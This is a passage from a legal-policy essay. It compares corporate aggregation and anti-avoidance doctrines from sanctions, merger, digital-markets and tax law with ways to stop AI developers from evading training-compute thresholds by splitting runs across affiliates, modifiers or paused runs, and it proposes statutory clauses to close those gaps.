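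The Treasury's sanctions office combines sanctioned owners' stakes in a company whether or not the owners are related. Americans may not deal with a person on its blocking list, or with a company owned "in the aggregate, directly or indirectly, 50 percent or more" by such people. If two sanctioned businessmen who have never met each hold 25 percent of a shipping firm, Americans may not deal with the firm, and nobody has to prove that the two acted together. The Treasury began combining stakes in 2014; its earlier guidance covered only single owners.

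Anyone who deals with the company must add up the ownership stakes. Barclays paid about $2.5 million in 2016 over transactions for customers that a sanctioned Zimbabwean state company owned. The rule is weak because it counts ownership but not control, so an owner could sell down to 49 percent and go on giving orders. The Treasury accounted for this when it took the Russian energy and metals group En+ off the list in 2019. It required Oleg Deripaska to cut his stake to about 45 percent and also restricted his voting rights.

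American merger law supplements its aggregation rules with 16 CFR 801.90, under which the authorities disregard any transaction or device used "for the purpose of avoiding the obligation to comply" and apply the law to "the substance of the transaction". The leading case concerns Canon's purchase of Toshiba's medical-equipment business in 2016 for about $6.1 billion. Toshiba needed the money on its books before its financial year ended in March, sooner than the authorities could review the deal. A company created for the purpose bought the voting shares for a token sum, while Canon paid the full price for an option to acquire them. The Justice Department treated this as a device for avoidance, and each company paid $2.5 million in 2019 to settle. Together, the payments were less than 0.1 percent of the purchase price, probably too little to deter other companies.

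The European Commission fined Canon €28 million for the same deal, and the EU's General Court upheld the fine in 2022. The Commission had treated the two steps as parts of a single merger, which required no finding about motive. The American rule depends on the parties' purpose, which was easy to show in this case because they had a deadline but would be much harder to show for a training plan that also saves money.

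Article 13 of the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the largest online platforms, forbids a company to "segment, divide, subdivide, fragment or split" its services to circumvent the thresholds. The main thresholds for each service are 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. In the best-known dispute about splitting, Apple told the Commission that it ran three Safari browsers and five App Stores, one for each kind of device, and that only the iPhone versions passed the thresholds. In September 2023 the Commission decided that Safari was one browser and the App Store one store, because each served the same purpose on every device. Apple challenged the App Store decision in the General Court. Because the Commission relied on the definition of a service rather than the ban on splitting, it never had to show why Apple divided its products. Drafters who define the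 regulated thing well will seldom need to rely on such a ban.

Article 13 also preserves the Commission's power to designate a company despite a split. In April 2024 it used its general designation power to cover the iPad's operating system, which was below the user threshold, without accusing Apple of splitting anything.

### What AI law joins

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run. Anything the provider later does to the model, or has others do on its behalf, counts as part of the same model, even after release. No time window applies, so a provider gains nothing by delaying later work. The draft guidelines were looser because a provider's own modifications could create a new model, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two texts.

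Different rules apply to a "downstream modifier", an outsider who changes the model without acting for the provider. The modifier becomes a provider itself if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. The Commission chose a fraction because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute, so a fixed threshold would treat modifiers of large and small models unevenly.

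A modifier that does not know the original model's compute and cannot estimate it must use a third of the relevant legal threshold instead: 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model is in the systemic-risk class, and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP otherwise. These defaults are normally stricter than a third of the original model's actual compute, because that model will have used more than the threshold. This is good drafting because the modifier gains nothing by not knowing the figure and has a reason to ask for it.

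The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts affiliates' revenue toward its $500 million test, but its definition of a frontier developer doesn't mention affiliates. An affiliate is a person that controls, is controlled by or is under common control with another, directly or through intermediaries. A frontier developer is a person who has trained or begun training a frontier model for which "the person has used, or intends to use" compute at the threshold level.

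### Three affiliates and one set of weights

Suppose a company has three subsidiaries and a law sets a limit of 10^25 FLOP. The first subsidiary trains a model with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, then the second and third in turn continue training the same weights with another 4 × 10^24 each. The finished model took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, 20 percent over the limit, but each subsidiary used only 40 percent of the limit.

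If the law forbids any person to use more than 10^25 FLOP, none of the three subsidiaries has broken it, because each used only 4 × 10^24. The European rules cover the model whether or not the subsidiaries are independent. If they work on behalf of one provider, all three runs belong to a single lifecycle and total 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If they claim to be independent, the second has added 100 percent of the original compute, and the third has added 50 percent of the 8 × 10^24 it inherited. Both exceed the one-third threshold and so become providers. The third must count the training behind the weights it started from, which brings its total to 1.2 × 10^25.

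California's threshold is ten times higher, so the equivalent case has three affiliates using 4 × 10^25 operations each. The model has taken 1.2 × 10^26 operations and is arguably a frontier model. But no single person has used more than 10^26, so on a literal reading none of the affiliates is a frontier developer. A court might avoid that result by treating the parent as the person who trained the model. Or it might conclude that the legislature left affiliates out deliberately, since it included them in the revenue test a few lines later. New York copied California's definitions and probably has the same problem. To fix it, the definition should count compute that the person "together with its affiliates" has used or intends to use.

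The European rules have a smaller gap. If a company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and a sister company adds 2.9 × 10^24, the total is 1.19 × 10^25, but the addition is only 32 percent of the original compute. If the sister company is not acting on the original provider's behalf, nobody becomes the provider of the larger model. The guidelines leave who made a modification to be decided case by case, and control over the weights may be an important factor. A rebuttable presumption that affiliates act for one another would settle most such cases and still let a sister company prove its independence.

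### Three unrelated modifiers

A common-control test does not cover unrelated companies that build on each other's work. Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Three unrelated companies then improve it, each starting from the previous version and using 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Each addition is less than a third of the original compute (1.33 × 10^25 FLOP), so none of the three becomes the model's provider. The final model has taken 7.6 × 10^25 FLOP, 90 percent more than the original. Each addition alone also used more than the 10^25 FLOP that would put a model trained from scratch in the systemic-risk class.

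The same work on the same model also has different legal effects depending on whether the modifier knows or can estimate the original developer's compute figure. If the developer has kept the figure secret and the modifier cannot estimate it, the default of 3.3 × 10^24 applies and the modifier becomes a provider.

According to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), the guidelines imply that the original provider remains responsible for someone else's modification below the one-third mark, unless the modifier markets the model under its own name or trademark. The European Commission justifies the one-third mark partly by what the original provider can reasonably foresee. But the provider may be unable to foresee the combined effect of three successive 30 percent additions, even if it could foresee the effect of one.

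The one-third mark is only an indicator, so the European Commission could still find that one of the additions changed the model significantly. But its *General FAQ* gives modifiers some reason to expect otherwise, because it describes them as becoming providers in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they pass one-third.

CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes a separate set of answers from the Commission's AI Office, in which obligations may change depending on how much a model is modified and who has operational control over the result. This approach is closer to the guidelines, but it gives those who modify models less certainty.

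The 50 Percent Rule suggests a better method, because it adds up the stakes of unrelated owners whether or not they cooperated. An AI law could likewise add up all modifications to the same weights, whoever made them. A modifier would become a provider once the compute used for all modifications since the last responsible provider, including its own, exceeded a third of that provider's total. In the example, the second company would bring the additions to 2.4 × 10^25, or 60 percent, and would become the provider. The count of additions would then restart, with 6.4 × 10^25 as the new total, and the third company would not become a provider because its addition would be only 19 percent of that total.

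For this to work, the second company must know how much compute the first one used. The law could require anyone who passes on modified weights to attach a record of the compute used so far, and could apply the Commission's default when the record is missing. A floor of 10^24 FLOP would protect hobbyists by exempting anyone who spends less than about $1 million, at the rough price of $100 million for 10^26 FLOP. Each company in the example spent about $12 million at that price, so it would not be exempt.

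### Who counts as related

Once the law counts compute by tracing a model's weights back to earlier models, no list of related persons is needed to calculate the model's total. The list is still useful for counting work that this tracing misses, such as generating training data with a sister company's model, and for deciding who owes the duties.

Control is difficult to define in this industry. Amazon and Google both hold minority stakes in Anthropic and sell it computing services. A test of ownership above 50 percent would miss these relationships, while a test of "influence" could group competing developers together and make each responsible for the others' models. The EPA's narrower idea of control fits better. A drafter could treat companies as related if one can decide what the other trains or what happens to the resulting weights, and presume that a majority owner has this power. An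 investor with a board seat but no say over either decision would not count as related.

A statute needs a separate provision for joint projects. According to the European Commission, when a model is developed for a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator but may be the consortium itself. The statute should specify in advance which of them is the provider, or require the members to do so, because otherwise each member can claim that another is responsible.

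Exemptions can also leave compute out of the total. The law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that New York's law exempts accredited in-state colleges that do academic research, as well as a public-private research partnership called Empire AI. An exemption should relieve a university of its own duties, but a company that later builds on the university's model weights should still have to count the university's compute in its total.

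### Accounts and data centres

The developer is best placed to add up all the compute because it plans the work. The Commission expects providers to estimate cumulative compute before the large pre-training run and to keep tracking it afterwards. Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that they will meet it.

A cloud company knows its customers' accounts, but it may not know what they are training or what they rent elsewhere. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, written soon after OpenAI released its o1 model in 2024, considers proposals to make data centres check the identity of customers who use enough compute to train a large model. If such a duty applies to each facility separately, a customer can spread one run over several facilities and stay below the threshold at each. This is difficult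 in practice, as the essay acknowledges, because chips in different places have to exchange updates to the model constantly, and distance slows the exchange.

A run of 10^26 operations spread across five places is harder to detect, but it still adds 10^26 operations to the model's legal total. The essay's argument is therefore strong against thresholds for facilities but weak against thresholds for models. For the cloud company's duty, the law should count together all accounts that a customer and its affiliates hold across the company's sites, much as banks add up a customer's cash transactions in a day.

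The regulator should add up computing use across competing cloud companies, and to do this it needs them to report at a lower level than the limit. If the limit is 10^26 operations and each cloud company reports any customer group that uses at least 10^25 for training, a developer would need at least eleven cloud companies to pass the limit without appearing in a report. How to link such workloads technically is a separate problem.

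### Regulating the company instead

Some of these difficulties disappear if the law regulates companies by their total spending on AI. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, proposes this for the largest developers. Its sample clause covers any individual or entity that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. Splitting a training run into ten smaller ones then doesn't help a developer avoid the rule, because together they cost about as much and all the spending counts.

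The paper also points out that a developer may run dozens or hundreds of small models together as one system, and no per-model total will measure the combination's capability. It adds that a law about models needs a test for when a changed model becomes a new one, whereas a company can report at regular intervals on everything it is training or running. If models come to learn continuously in use, a per-model rule will also have to define when training ends. These are real advantages of regulating companies rather than models, especially for duties that concern the company anyway, such as protecting algorithmic secrets or checking staff.

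A company can still divide itself. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts have ways to deal with this, and that any bad-faith attempt would be obvious with so few developers at the frontier. But an obvious split is not necessarily unlawful, and their sample clause does not mention affiliates. The doctrines they cite are also not equally useful. "Veil piercing", which makes owners answer for their company's liabilities, usually requires some abuse of the corporate form. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a pollution case, the Supreme Court confirmed that a parent is not liable merely because it owns and controls a subsidiary.

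The "integrated enterprise" test in employment law is a closer match, because courts already use it to apply a numerical threshold. American discrimination law applies to employers with at least 15 workers, and a court can count two companies' workers together if the companies share management, operations, ownership and control of staffing. Even so, a statute that expressly combines affiliates settles the question before anyone goes to court.

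Reported spending also depends on accounting, so drafters have to specify what counts. If a company buys $3 billion worth of chips and spreads the cost over five years, its accounts show $600 million a year, which is below the trigger. Free or discounted computing from an investor may hardly appear in the accounts. A drafter can address both problems by valuing computing at its market price in the year of use, though this makes the definition longer.

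New entrants are harder to cover. At $100 million for 10^26 operations, a young company could train several models above the American threshold before its spending reached $1 billion. Spin-offs raise a similar problem. If a covered company transfers a team and a set of weights to a new firm that it does not control, the spending history stays with the original company. A successor clause could transfer the duties along with the weights. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach would miss dangerous models well behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer for them.

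New York has tried two tests based on a company's finances. The first version of its law covered developers that had trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on compute for such models, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Spending on models below the frontier definition did not count, so a developer that trained only those models was not covered, however much it spent. The revenue test that replaced the spending test is easier to check, but it misses a start-up that spends billions of its investors' money before it sells anything.

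Cooley reports that the amended law also requires large frontier developers to disclose certain beneficial owners in a statement they must renew at least every two years. This helps the regulator identify corporate groups, but only those that already count as large.

It is probably best to use both triggers, so that the law covers a company if its group passes a spending limit or if it trains or takes over a model whose weights pass a compute limit. An entrant that trains one very large model is then covered early, and an established developer cannot escape coverage by making its models smaller. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a related hybrid, in which one model above 10^26 operations brings all of a company's risky activities under the law, and consider it a sensible intermediate step.

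### How well aggregation carries over

Aggregation works better in AI rules than most borrowed tools because it depends so little on purpose. Once the law treats runs that share weights as one run and companies under common control as one company, the enforcer does not have to show what the legislature was worried about or why the developer chose its structure. But a court applying a looser phrase such as "substantially related" will look for the law's purpose, which California's legislature left less clear than the EU did.

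An aggregation rule also doesn't need AI training to have a normal pattern. Companies set up subsidiaries for tax, hiring and liability reasons, and the rule can treat all of them alike without deciding which are suspicious. The enforcer has to prove control and the ancestry of the weights. Corporate records usually show control. Ancestry is harder to prove when a developer denies it, so the law should require developers to keep records of the weights they start from.

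Within one corporate group, a developer can add up its compute before training starts, and a regulator can intervene while a limit still matters. With published weights, unrelated parties may pass the limit months after release, when nobody can withdraw the model. The regulator can then use aggregation to determine who owes reports and tests, but not to keep the capability from spreading.

Adding up runs and companies puts some burden on honest companies. A modifier would depend on figures from others it has never dealt with, and a false record could make it a provider without its knowledge. The law should let it rely on a record it had no reason to doubt, and give it time to comply once it learns the true total. For reporting duties, a drafter can count companies and runs together broadly. For a ban on training, it would be safer to count together only companies under actual control and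 runs that share weights, and to let a developer ask for an advance ruling before it starts.

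## Judging arrangements by substance rather than form

An aggregation rule counts together only the runs and companies that its drafter thought to describe. Tax courts have long handled unforeseen arrangements by applying the law to what people actually did, regardless of its legal form, a principle known as substance over form. Judges developed it case by case, and some of the cases clearly show its limits.

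### Gregory v. Helvering

Evelyn Gregory owned all the shares in United Mortgage Corporation, which held 1,000 shares in Monitor Securities. She wanted to sell the Monitor shares and keep the proceeds. If United Mortgage had given her the shares, she would have owed tax on their full value as a dividend. But American law did not tax shareholders when a company reorganised, and its definition of a reorganisation included moving assets to another company controlled by the same shareholders.

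She therefore routed the shares through a new company, Averill, which was formed on 18 September 1928, according to Freeman Law's case summary, *Gregory v. Helvering*. Three days later United Mortgage transferred the Monitor shares to Averill, which issued all its own shares to Gregory. On 24 September she dissolved Averill, received the Monitor shares and sold them the same day. According to Surf Wiki, an online encyclopedia, she sold them for $133,333 and reported a gain of $76,008. The tax commissioner ignored Averill and taxed her as if United Mortgage had paid her a dividend in Monitor shares, as the appeals court recorded in *Helvering v. Gregory*.

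In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that taxpayers may reduce their tax by lawful means and that the plan conformed to the terms of the statute. It still ruled against Gregory, relying on the meaning of "reorganization" rather than on her motive. Averill existed for six days, did no business and was never meant to do any, so the Court held that no reorganisation had taken place in the sense the statute intended.

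### When courts join separate steps

American courts later developed the step-transaction doctrine, under which a court treats formally separate steps as one transaction and taxes the result. They use three tests to decide when to apply it.

Under the binding-commitment test, separate steps count as one transaction only if the parties were legally bound to take the later steps when they took the first. In *Commissioner v. Gordon* (1968), a telephone company distributed about 57 percent of a subsidiary's shares in 1961 and the rest in 1963. The Supreme Court refused to treat this as a single distribution because the company had no obligation in 1961 to distribute the remaining shares.

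Under the end-result test, a court joins the steps if the parties intended from the outset to reach a particular outcome and took each step as part of that plan. Under the mutual-interdependence test, it joins them if the earlier steps would have been pointless without the later ones. The Tax Court applied all three tests in *Penrod v. Commissioner* (1987), in which a family exchanged its McDonald's restaurants for McDonald's shares and sold most of the shares within a year. The tax authority argued that this was really a sale for cash. The court treated the steps separately because it believed the family had meant to keep the shares and had later changed its mind.

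The House of Lords took a similar approach in *W.T. Ramsay Ltd v Inland Revenue Commissioners* (1981). A farming company with a taxable gain had bought a ready-made scheme that produced a supposedly tax-free gain on a loan and a matching, deductible loss on shares. The Lords looked at the scheme as a whole and found neither a gain nor a loss. British courts now treat *Ramsay* as a way of reading statutes. They ask what a provision is for, and then whether the facts, viewed realistically, fall within it.

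The *Ramsay* approach sometimes favours the taxpayer. In *Barclays Mercantile v Mawson* (2004), a finance company bought a gas pipeline and leased it back to the seller. The Lords allowed it tax relief because the statute required only that the buyer had spent money on equipment for its leasing trade. In *Hurstwood v Rossendale* (2021), by contrast, landlords had leased empty buildings to shell companies, which became liable for the property tax and then went into liquidation or dissolved. The UK Supreme Court held that, on the facts alleged, the landlords still owed the tax, because it read the statute as taxing a person with a real ability to put the building to use. A court could reason in the same way about an AI developer that put a shell company in charge of a training run.

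### A paused training run

Suppose a law requires a licence from anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, and does not mention earlier training done by someone else. Company A stops a run at 9 × 10^25 operations and sells the weights to an unrelated company, Company B. Company B resumes training and uses another 4 × 10^25 operations. The model has taken 1.3 × 10^26 operations to train, but neither company has used more than 10^26.

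A counting rule that traces weights, like the European Commission's, would settle this case without any substance-over-form doctrine. Otherwise, a court would have to decide whether there were one or two training runs, and the three tests give different answers on different facts.

| Facts of the sale | Binding commitment | End result | Mutual interdependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Company A starts, the two companies sign a contract that obliges Company B to finish the run; the weights are of little use until it does | One run | One run | One run |
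| Company B has no obligation, but Company A planned from the start for it to take the model to 1.3 × 10^26; the model already works well enough to sell | Two runs | One run | Two runs |
| Company A goes bankrupt halfway through, with no earlier plan to sell; the weights are of little use until someone finishes the run | Two runs | Two runs | One run |
| Company A finishes a working model and sells it months later to Company B, which has plans of its own | Two runs | Two runs | Two runs |

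Technical evidence can help show whether Company A's run was complete. Many developers shrink the corrections to the parameters towards the end of a run, and a model taken before that point performs worse than its compute would suggest. If Company B also bought the running averages that the training program uses to calculate each correction, it probably bought an unfinished run. This evidence is not conclusive, because some developers keep the corrections at a constant size so that they can stop at any point. A court would also look at the price, the length of the pause, whether Company A's engineers and data moved with the weights, and who received the final model.

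The binding-commitment test is too easy to avoid, since the companies can leave the promise out of the contract. The end-result test depends on internal plans, which may be hard to obtain. Mutual interdependence is the best starting point for AI because an independent engineer can check most of the facts. It also covers the bankrupt company's run, even though nobody there was trying to avoid the rule. This is acceptable for a licensing rule because the finished model is just as capable and Company B can apply for a licence before it resumes the run.

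Treating the runs as one does not determine who needed the licence. In *Esmark v. Commissioner* (1988), the Tax Court was willing to combine real steps but not to invent new ones. A court might therefore hesitate to say that Company A had carried out Company B's training, so the statute should specify who needs a licence when runs are combined.

### The economic-substance test

Congress codified a related doctrine in 2010 as section 7701(o) of the tax code. Under the text quoted in Federal Tax Procedure Blog's *Liberty Global's Tax Scam Fails in Tenth Circuit* (2026), a transaction to which the doctrine is relevant has economic substance only if it passes both parts of a test:

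- it changes the taxpayer's economic position in a meaningful way, apart from federal income tax effects; and
- the taxpayer has a substantial purpose for it, apart from those effects.

An older case, *Knetsch v. United States* (1960), shows a deal that fails. A man borrowed from an insurance company at 3.5 percent to buy that company's bonds, which paid 2.5 percent, and deducted the interest he paid from his taxable income. Without the deduction, he was certain to lose money.

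A taxpayer who fails the test pays a penalty of 20 percent of the underpaid tax, or 40 percent if the tax return did not disclose the transaction. The trade article *Tax Court Addresses Economic Substance and Disclosure Penalties in Micro-Captive Case* (2025) explains that liability is strict, so the penalty applies whatever the taxpayer intended. Even honest reliance on a lawyer's opinion is no defence. According to Crowe's *Codified Economic Substance*, until 2022 tax officials needed an executive's approval to raise the doctrine, and they have apparently used it more often since.

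The recent litigation is about the word "relevant". The statute directs courts to decide whether the doctrine is relevant as if Congress had never codified it, but earlier courts had never put the question in those terms. In *Patel v. Commissioner*, decided in November 2025, a couple had deducted payments to captive insurance companies, which the insured or its owners control. The Tax Court held that relevance is a separate question from the two-part test, according to Tax Controversy 360's *Tax Court confirms codified economic substance doctrine requires threshold relevancy determination* (2025). To decide relevance, the court looked at how earlier courts had treated similar deductions. It found the doctrine relevant and ruled against the couple on both parts of the test. It also upheld the 40 percent penalty, because disclosure after filing the return comes too late.

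The other case concerned Liberty Global, a telecommunications group that found a gap in the 2017 tax reform. Over four days in December 2018, it carried out a plan called Project Soy. Three steps between related companies created $4.8 billion of earnings on paper. The group then sold a Belgian subsidiary to its British parent at a gain of $2.4 billion, and the paper earnings let it treat the gain as a dividend and deduct it in full. The Treasury had issued a regulation to close the gap, but the trial court struck it down because the Treasury had skipped public consultation. That left the doctrine as the government's main argument.

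Liberty Global admitted that the first three steps failed both parts of the test. It argued only that the doctrine was not relevant to basic business choices, such as forming a company or choosing its tax status. In *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States of America* (2026), the Tenth Circuit rejected this argument by two votes to one. The majority held that the doctrine is relevant whenever a taxpayer uses the code mechanically to obtain a benefit that Congress did not intend. It also judged the four steps together, because the statute defines a transaction to include a series of transactions and because it feared that taxpayers would otherwise protect any scheme by adding an ordinary step. Rosenberg (2019), in *Codification of the Economic Substance Doctrine*, had pointed out that the choice of which steps to test can decide a case.

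Judge Eid, dissenting, would apply the doctrine only where the tax benefit depends on a term whose meaning reflects economic reality, such as "loss" or "indebtedness". She argued that where Congress lets taxpayers choose a legal form, they may choose it for tax reasons alone. Business groups told the court that the majority had given the tax authority unlimited discretion, according to Crowell & Moring's *Amici Rally Behind Liberty Global* (2026). In August the full court voted nine to three against rehearing the case, according to Colorado Politics' *10th Circuit rejects invitation for full-court review of tax-avoidance case* (2026).

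Their fear is partly justified, since the majority never explained how a taxpayer could tell in advance which benefits Congress intended. The problem would be worse under an AI statute with the same wording, because no case law shows when such a doctrine is relevant to training a model.

### Engineering reasons

In *Knetsch*, the judges could see that the deal made no sense without the tax saving. The same reasoning rarely works for AI, because even a run split solely to escape a limit produces a real model that customers will pay for. In the example, Company B now owns the weights and Company A has the money, so both have changed their economic position and the sale would easily pass the first part of the test.

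The second part would have to be whether the arrangement had a substantial engineering or commercial reason apart from the limit. Engineers can nearly always offer one. Company A could say that the model had stopped improving quickly or that it needed the chips for another project. Courts in the tax cases have disagreed about how good a reason has to be. In *Perrigo v. United States*, a dispute over a drug company's transfer of rights to a foreign affiliate, the court said that the purpose requirement "is not a demanding standard", according to the law firm Davis Polk. The trial court in *Liberty Global* was stricter, holding that a step can be "in furtherance" of some aim without that aim being a substantial purpose of the step, according to Tax Controversy 360's *Section 7701(o)*.

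A drafter could make the test stricter by requiring that the reason be enough to justify the arrangement's actual cost. Suppose stopping and restarting the run costs $10 million in idle chips and repeated work, while the pause frees chips worth $2 million to another project. The engineering reason is genuine, but it does not explain the decision. The court could also compare the run with the developer's earlier ones. If Company A had trained its last three models without a break, it would have to explain why it stopped this one at 90 percent of the limit.

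However, this stricter test would not help against distillation, which developers often choose for the savings alone. Purpose tests therefore work best against clumsy arrangements that cost more than the direct route. Lawyers will also prepare their clients for these tests. Davis Polk already advises clients to document their non-tax reasons for a deal when they make it, and AI companies would no doubt get the same advice.

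The lower penalty for disclosure would transfer to AI rules better than the purpose test. A developer that reports a sale of unfinished weights before anyone resumes training could face a smaller fine if the regulator later counts the training runs as one. Since there is no unpaid tax to base the fine on, it would need a new base, and the cost of the compute would be a simple one. Strict liability would be too harsh at first, when nobody could predict how courts would apply the test.

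### Exact numbers in American courts

The main legal objection is that a court may apply an exact number literally, whatever the rule's purpose. In *United States v. Locke* (1985), a statute required owners of mining claims to file an annual notice "prior to December 31". The Locke family filed on 31 December and lost its claims, although Congress had probably meant the end of the year. The Supreme Court reasoned that a deadline has to fall somewhere and will always be harsh on those who just miss it. British courts can read a formula just as literally. In *Mayes v HMRC* (2011), the Court of Appeal let an artificial life-insurance scheme succeed because the tax rules used a fixed calculation that did not depend on economic effect.

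This objection is strong for the number itself. No court is likely to read 10^26 as 9 × 10^25, and none of these doctrines would apply to a developer that reaches the same capability with less compute through better algorithms. But the dispute over the paused run is about the wording around the number, which determines what counts as one model and who trained it. *Gregory* also depended on the meaning of a word. A judge could leave the limit unchanged and still hold that both companies' work was a single act of training. Even Judge Eid's narrow approach might allow this, since "trained" describes something that happened rather than a legal form that Congress lets people choose.

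American courts might not go that far. Textualism, the view that judges should follow the ordinary meaning of a statute's words rather than its supposed purpose, is now the leading approach on the Supreme Court. Section 7701(o) applies only to income tax, so an enforcer could cite it in an AI case only as an analogy.

### Abuse of rights in EU law

The Court of Justice of the European Union reads a provision's words together with its context and aims, partly because EU laws exist in 24 equally authoritative language versions whose wording can differ. The Court also applies a general principle that nobody may rely on EU law for abusive ends.

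The European Court of Justice set out its test for abuse of value added tax (VAT) rules in *Halifax* (2006). Halifax, a British bank, was building call centres and could recover less than 5 percent of the VAT on the work, because most banking is exempt from the tax. It routed the work through subsidiaries so that the group could recover all of it. The Court held that an arrangement is abusive if it produces a tax advantage contrary to the purpose of the rules, despite formally complying with them, and if objective factors show that the advantage was its essential aim. The authorities must then tax the parties as if the abuse had not happened.

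Two limits in *Halifax* would help AI developers. First, the principle does not apply where the activity may have some explanation other than the tax advantage, so engineering reasons would carry weight. However, the Court accepted in *Part Service* (2008) that the tax advantage need only be the principal aim, not the sole one. Second, a finding of abuse cannot lead to a penalty without a clear legal basis.

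In two judgments of February 2019, known as the Danish cases, the Court extended the principle to direct tax. Danish companies had paid interest and dividends to companies elsewhere in the EU, which could pass the money on to owners outside the EU. The payments were free of Danish tax under EU directives. The Court held that Denmark had to refuse the exemption if the arrangement was abusive, even without a Danish statute requiring it. It listed signs of abuse, such as a company that passes on nearly all its income soon after receiving it and has no real business. The AI equivalent would be a company that holds a model's weights for a few days between two training runs and has no engineers or chips.

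These cases all concerned people who claimed a benefit under EU law. A developer that keeps its model below 10^25 FLOP claims no benefit and merely stays outside a category, so the Court would have to extend the abuse principle to impose duties on it. The Court may never need to, because the Commission can designate models below that threshold.

### Writing the principle into an AI statute

American legislatures can answer the textualist objection by enacting the principle themselves. Congress codified economic substance partly because a trial judge, in a case called *Coltec*, had said that using the doctrine against someone who had complied with the code would violate the separation of powers, as the Tenth Circuit recounts. A judge who follows the text then has a text to follow. The experience with "relevant" suggests that a clause for AI should state exactly when it applies. For example:

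> In deciding whether a person has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, two training runs on the same weights count as one if (a) the weights from the earlier run would have been of little use without the later run, or (b) a person who carried out the earlier run planned the later run before the earlier one ended. This applies even if different persons carried out the runs or each run had a technical or commercial reason. The person who takes the combined run past the limit, and any person who planned the combined run, has trained the model.

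This clause covers every case in the table except the last, in which Company A sold a finished model to a buyer with its own plans. To cover that case too, the legislature would have to count inherited compute in every case. The clause relies on mutual interdependence and advance planning rather than the developer's reasons, because reasons are easy to supply. Broader powers to deny the benefit of avoidance belong in a statutory general anti-avoidance rule.

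Even a well-drafted clause would be slow to enforce through the courts. The Tenth Circuit ruled on Project Soy more than seven years after the company carried it out. A licensing rule has to work before training resumes, so the statute could bar the buyer of unfinished weights from continuing training past the limit until it has either a licence or an advance ruling that the runs are separate. The statute could also give the regulator a short deadline to answer.

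## Applying a general anti-avoidance rule

A clause that counts two training runs on the same weights as one does not cover a developer who trains two separate models and runs them as one system. A general anti-avoidance rule (GAAR) is a statutory power to deny a benefit obtained by abusing other provisions. It can reach arrangements that the legislature did not foresee when it wrote those provisions.

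Canada enacted its general anti-avoidance rule for tax in 1988, after years of closing loopholes one at a time. The Supreme Court of Canada recounts in *Deans Knight Income Corp. v. Canada* (2023) how each amendment made the law more convoluted and gave tax advisers new gaps to exploit. Corporate tax revenue for 1985–86 fell $1.2 billion short of the first forecast, which officials attributed largely to companies' unexpected use of old losses. AI law could repeat this cycle if legislatures add a clause for each new training technique.

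### How the rule works

Courts and tax authorities usually apply a GAAR in four steps:

1. They identify the benefit, if necessary by comparing what the taxpayer did with what it might reasonably have done otherwise.
2. They decide whether the taxpayer had an avoidance purpose.
3. They decide whether the result abuses the provisions involved.
4. They recharacterise the arrangement and work out the tax without the benefit.

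The purpose step excludes most ordinary business, and most of the litigation is about abuse. The three best-known versions define abuse differently.

| | Canada, section 245 | UK, Finance Act 2013 | EU Anti-Tax Avoidance Directive, Article 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The tax benefit was one of the main purposes | The tax advantage was the main purpose or one of them | The tax advantage was the main purpose or one of them |
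| Abuse | The result misuses particular provisions, or abuses them read as a whole | Nobody could reasonably regard the arrangement as a reasonable course of action | The advantage defeats the purpose of the tax law, and the arrangement lacks valid commercial reasons that reflect economic reality |
| Penalty | 25 percent of the extra tax, if the taxpayer did not disclose the transaction | 60 percent of the tax advantage | Left to member states |

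Canada tightened its general anti-avoidance rule in 2024. Under the earlier text of the Government of Canada's *Income Tax Act* (1985), a transaction was exempt if it was done primarily for purposes other than the tax benefit. Under the current text, it is exempt only if the tax benefit was not one of its main purposes. Suppose a developer split an AI project mainly because two sites had spare power, but also to stay below a licensing limit. The split would be exempt under an AI law that used the old test, but probably not under one that used the new test.

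The amended section also makes a serious lack of economic substance an important sign of abuse. One indicator is that the taxpayer expected more from the tax benefit than from the rest of the deal. A 2023 draft went further by presuming abuse in such cases, according to Ding (2023) in *Current Cases*. The 25 percent penalty is also new. Before the amendment, a successful GAAR reassessment only removed the tax benefit, according to the law-firm site TaxPage (2026). The tax authority also gained three extra years to reassess undisclosed transactions.

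The UK rule is deliberately narrower. Under its definition of abuse, known as the double-reasonableness test, a judge who finds a scheme unreasonable must still let it stand if a reasonable person could take the opposite view. The judge considers whether the results fit the policy of the law, whether any steps are contrived or abnormal, and whether the scheme exploits a shortcoming in the provisions. The tax authority bears the burden of proof. Before acting, it must normally obtain an opinion from an independent advisory panel. Courts must take that opinion into account but are not bound by it.

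The EU's version would be the weakest model for AI, because almost any training run has a valid commercial reason. The British test depends on a shared idea of what a reasonable training plan looks like, and methods change too fast for one to form. A court applying the Canadian rule compares the result with the provision's purpose, which it can do even in an unfamiliar field as long as it can identify that purpose.

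### *Deans Knight*: staying below a share threshold

In *Deans Knight*, an investor got what the law reserved for a controlling shareholder without holding enough shares to count as one. The case is therefore the closest tax precedent for a developer that gets the equivalent of a covered model while staying under a compute limit.

A Canadian company can deduct past losses from later profits. It loses that right if a person or group acquires control of it, unless the company carries on the same or a similar business. Control here generally means holding enough shares to elect a majority of the board.

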